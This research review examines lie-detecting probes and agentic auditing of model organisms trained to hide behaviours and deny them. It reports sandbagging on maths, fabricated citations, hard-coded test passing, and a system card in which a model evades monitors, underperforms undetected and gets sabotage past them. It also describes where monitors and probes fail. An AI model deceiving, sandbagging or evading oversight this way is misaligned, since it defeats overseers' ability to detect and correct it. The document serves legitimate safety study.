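In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 model organisms of seven types. One type fabricates citations, another deliberately does badly at mathematics, and all of the organisms deny their behavior when asked. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the relevant belief. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies but only 0.75 on the organisms. At a threshold set on ordinary text, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.52, and guessing gives 0.50. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied, kept more signal but also fell to a median AUROC of 0.75. They concluded that current detectors could not support high-confidence claims about beliefs.

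Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results on seven of these organisms. Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS) is their collection of 163,016 training transcripts from 28 families. Most of its falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so a reader can label the transcripts without examining the model. The researchers balanced the collection between falsehoods and honest statements and controlled for length. Using another language model as the judge, they estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong.

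About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up:

| First answer | Follow-up reply "Yes" | Follow-up reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Lie |
| Deceptive | Lie | Honest |

To label the follow-up reply, a probe must combine the reply itself with the honesty of the first answer, because neither is enough alone. Ally-only training lacks this kind of separation. In the families built from models' own lies, the collection also mixes text the model wrote with text it did not write, so that a probe cannot use authorship as a shortcut.

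The most expressive of the study's four probe designs, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. For most tests on model organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". They also measured a simple alternative, self-report, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie. Recall in the table is measured at a false positive rate of at most 2 percent.

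| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
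| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods, and the median recall was 40 percent for the probe and 39 percent for self-report. The probe therefore detects something real in most of these models, but on average it gives an auditor little more information than the probabilities of the model's own reply to the follow-up. Self-report could fail if a model also learned to give confident false denials in that reply.

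The mathematics organism illustrates the labelling problem. The probe's AUROC on it rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. That is plausible, but the example could also make the lie easier to detect for other reasons.

The improvement over Cooney and colleagues' probe has more than one cause. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on honest answers to similar control questions, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the earlier one. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one of the four deeper layers, scored between 0.74 and 0.86. The axial design accounts for about half the gap or more, depending on the layer. The studies also differ in training data, questions and the models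 they average over, and nobody has separated these effects. On the mathematics organism, the newer probe did slightly worse, scoring 0.70 against about 0.74.

### The same denial from two models

The most direct evidence in the FIBS study comes from two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5 percent and caught 94 percent of the lies at a false positive rate of 3 percent.

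A text classifier could not do this, because the visible conversation does not determine who is lying. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against wording as the explanation than a high score on ordinary conversations would be. It does not by itself rule out every other explanation. The two organisms have different weights, so a probe might detect the model instead of the lie.

A comparison within one model largely answers that objection. The Bird Labs organism recommends the company to enterprise customers who ask about graphics processors, and denies doing so. After training, it still behaves normally with free customers. A single line in the system prompt identifies the type of customer. The probe's AUROC was 99.7 percent for the denials to enterprise customers, which are lies, and 75 percent for the denials to free customers, of which it flagged only 2 percent.

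The probe may be detecting an active hidden goal rather than a lie about it, since both are present when the model denies the goal to enterprise customers. The model was also trained to admit the goal to enterprise customers who give a password. A low score on those honest admissions would suggest that the probe detects lies rather than the hidden goal.

Both teams also selected lies that the model had acknowledged in its written reasoning, even though the probes in the matched test had no access to that reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned about such selection, because a model that deceives without writing about it may have different internal activations.

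Audit results for the Bird Labs organism also depend on which type of customer the auditor poses as. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would get a truthful denial and a low probe score, even though it lies to enterprise customers.

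## Do internal tools help auditors? 2026

A probe can flag a lie only in a conversation where the model tells one, so an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding must first find such a conversation. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a fault in an image network when they haven't been told what the fault is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on language models, with an AI agent as the investigator.

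### Fifty-six models to investigate

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many ordinary replies, while others appear only in certain settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

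The researchers used two training methods, in case one made a behaviour easier to find. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers had an automated attacker extract confessions, removed the confessions from the replies, and trained the models again. The milder version of this retraining taught the models to imitate the cleaned replies, and the stricter version, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. The researchers ended up with 56 models, one for each combination of fourteen behaviours, two training methods and two ways of suppressing confessions.

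The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the ten was right. The comparison took 11,648 runs, 16 for each combination of model and tool set, with 13 tool sets in all.

These rules are more forgiving than a real audit. A company would have little use for ten reported problems if nine were false. Every model in the benchmark also has something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

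### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target model on all of them and gave the agent the results, all without reading activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, many inputs at once | 58.0% |
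| Target writes the user's messages, many inputs at once | 53.2% |
| Agent's tool supplies the first words of each reply, many inputs at once | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools used the model's activations:

- Two steering tools added a direction to the activations and showed the agent the altered reply beside the normal one. One direction came from the difference between honest and dishonest replies. The other came from the difference between replies that begin with a confession and replies that begin blandly.
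- A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were active in the model.
- The logit lens applied the model's final step to an earlier layer, to show which words the model would predict from there.
- Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, described the target's activations in words.

*AuditBench* is not direct evidence for or against probes, because none of these tools is a trained probe. The honesty direction comes closest, since a difference between activations can also serve as a probe's weights, but this tool used it to steer the model, not to score replies.

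The value of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Among models with the milder suppression of confessions, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for those trained on documents, but the rate for those trained on conversations was about 34 percent with or without them. For the KTO models, the agent's success rate was lower with internal tools than without them, by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

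These gains and losses roughly cancel out over all 56 models, but the tools differed widely. Steering toward honesty lowered the agent's success rate by 13 points. The published averages imply that the other four tools raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and steering toward confession were the strongest, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

In one case, an internal tool did give the agent a lead it would otherwise have missed. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two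 of the tools that generate many inputs.

No internal tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. One reason may be that the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles ran on 50 fixed prompts, so the agent could not use them on a conversation it found suspicious. Making the target write the user's messages worked much better. The target generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

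The KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest targets. The average success rate on them was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of model best resembles a future system with a real hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations, so a fault that arises more diffusely may be harder to find.

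### Clues the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a language model the true behaviour and a tool's output, and asked it whether the output pointed to the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes ignored a tool, and it never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. After reading the summaries of automated conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it find a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But they reduced its successes from 60 to 37 with a model that withholds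 information to protect animals. Steering models toward honesty produced false leads because they often confessed to faults they did not have.

The agent also failed to interpret good clues. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the known test cases. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

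A clue is much easier to recognise if you already know the answer, which is a reason to be cautious about published examples of interpretability tools. For example, a feature about programming formats looks revealing to a reader who has just learned that the model cheats at programming. Better investigators may recognise more of these clues without knowing the answer. Developers have released much more capable models than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that stronger agents may need less help using their tools.

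### Known and unknown faults

A supervised probe needs labelled examples. To train one that detects a bias toward Russia, someone has to collect replies with and without the bias, and nobody would do that without already suspecting it. Auditors can then use the probe to test their suspicion, but not to discover the bias in the first place. The concept vectors in the 2022 study had the same limitation, since they exposed a hospital tag only if the user had listed the tag as a concept.

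An auditor could train probes for a long list of possible faults, but false alarms would accumulate. If each of 100 probes has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging a sound model, the chance that at least one will flag it is 87 percent. The probes would also miss any fault not on the list.

Auditors have to get their suspicions from elsewhere. *AuditBench* suggests having a language model generate many varied inputs, and using autoencoders and activation oracles as a second source. Auditors can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that did this identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams of human investigators found a goal that the organisers had trained into a model.

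But the label need not name the fault. A probe trained on statements the model can identify as false might flag a denial whatever fault it conceals. The FIBS probe did this for several hidden behaviours, though the models' own answer probabilities worked about as well. Broad labels like this are the best reason to think that probes could help with faults nobody has guessed.

A model that flatters everyone may never say anything it believes to be false, so a lie detector would have nothing to detect until someone asked about the flattery. It also works only if someone starts a conversation in which the model lies. It would be sensible to generate thousands of varied conversations, ask the model after each one whether it had answered truthfully, and read those with the highest probe scores. *AuditBench* did not test this.

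### Checking a probe without knowing what the model believes

According to an informal critique of deception probes, researchers can train a probe without understanding how the model works, but they need that understanding, or very good behavioural evidence, to find out whether the probe detects deception. The argument rests partly on the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues described.

The critique also raises the practical problem of setting a threshold. To judge whether a score is unusually high, an auditor needs scores from comparable models that are sound. But models trained differently write replies that vary in length and style, which can shift a probe's scores even when no model is lying. The argument does not apply to probes that detect jailbreaks, because people can usually label a request by reading it.

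This objection is strong against treating a probe score as a verdict, but weaker against using the score to choose which conversations to investigate. Behavioural evidence may be enough to validate a probe on some models, and the probe could then screen far more conversations than people could examine. It could still fail on the model under audit in a way that no test model revealed.

### Internal measurements in the companies' own reports

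Companies publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes sections on measuring evaluation awareness that the model does not express. A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, which matters because it might behave better when it thinks someone is checking. The card also covers experiments that inhibit the internal representations of this awareness. Such experiments can test whether a model uses what a tool detects, provided that they also inhibit random directions for comparison.

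*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, reports that Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify causally important autoencoder features. Gradient saliency maps apply the same approach to pixels. The 2018 results for photographs do not directly apply to features, but altering the features would still be a better test of whether they matter.

The card also used emotion probes. *Section 5*, a summary of the card's model welfare chapter, describes them as linear probes built from activations on synthetic stories. A text-only baseline would be especially informative for these probes, because Barenholtz's word vectors could also identify the emotion in short stories. The summary also reports that the representations influence behaviour, which such a baseline would not rule out.

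In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The claim about awareness describes the model's internal state and affects what a developer should do next. A model that doesn't recognise a boundary may need clearer instructions, but a model that knowingly crosses one has a different problem.

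The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

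The definition makes this a claim about what the model uses, but the judge only reads the evidence and does not alter any activations. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. The 43 percent is also not an error rate, so it doesn't show how often the method finds awareness where there is none. One check would be to give the judge readouts from a different transcript and count how many scores of 6 or more remain. If the number hardly fell, the judge would be relying on the transcript rather than the activations, much as guided backpropagation relied on the photograph. Anthropic's and Google's papers on filters are better examples because both reported false alarms and Google's also reported missed attacks.

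Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, is low. It argues separately that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The second argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, because even a perfect result from every available probe would cover only the faults someone had thought to label. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

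OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond written reasoning. Probes are an obvious candidate, though needing an alternative doesn't show that they work.

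### What outside assessors can see

To check a company's probe properly, an outside assessor needs access to the model's activations or a lot of data about the probe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while the company is using the model internally.

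Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. Six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026) adds that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that the company cannot veto their findings.

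OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), offer resources such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The table lists the published terms that come closest to permitting work with probes.

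| Assessor | Relevant access |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools and compute for independent tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, written reasoning, and some of its own tools |

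None of these descriptions mentions training a probe or comparing one with a randomized network. Broad access may well allow both, but an outsider cannot tell. Only Goodfire's terms refer to model internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Of these assessors, Goodfire has the clearest access to internals but is the least like an independent auditor, though it also plans to publish some findings.

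A text-only classifier is the baseline that requires the least access. Transluce will receive many transcripts from earlier training and testing. If OpenAI also supplied the labels and a probe's scores, Transluce could compare such a classifier with the probe without needing activations.

Assessors also face limits on what they can publish. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it may not publish results about such models. It will publicly report which requests for further access OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Before publishing anything they learn from an employee, they must establish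 it independently or have OpenAI formally confirm it.

The amount that companies withhold varies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's later assessment of the company's research pace, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table would help readers of a probe result. Error rates and baseline scores reveal little about how a company trains its models, so an assessor could reasonably ask to publish them even if the activations stay secret.

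### Proposed standards

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports and how they checked that the result is valid. In one of its examples, METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring. The playbook covers capabilities and safeguards, explicitly excludes misalignment, and gives no guidance on probes, but its advice to state which claim a test supports still applies to them.

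*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for interpretability research itself. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticism after publication, and guidelines can develop from that record.

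The draft guidelines by Lan and colleagues already include two tests for probes. The first is to run a method on random models or scrambled labels and check that its results get worse. The second is to follow up a probe by intervening on the model. Lan and colleagues describe these as minimum requirements and warn against treating them as a checklist. The warning is wise because the first test, applied as written, would reject some good jailbreak filters and pass some faulty deception probes. A usable standard would have to specify the baseline for each kind of claim and how large a difference counts as passing.
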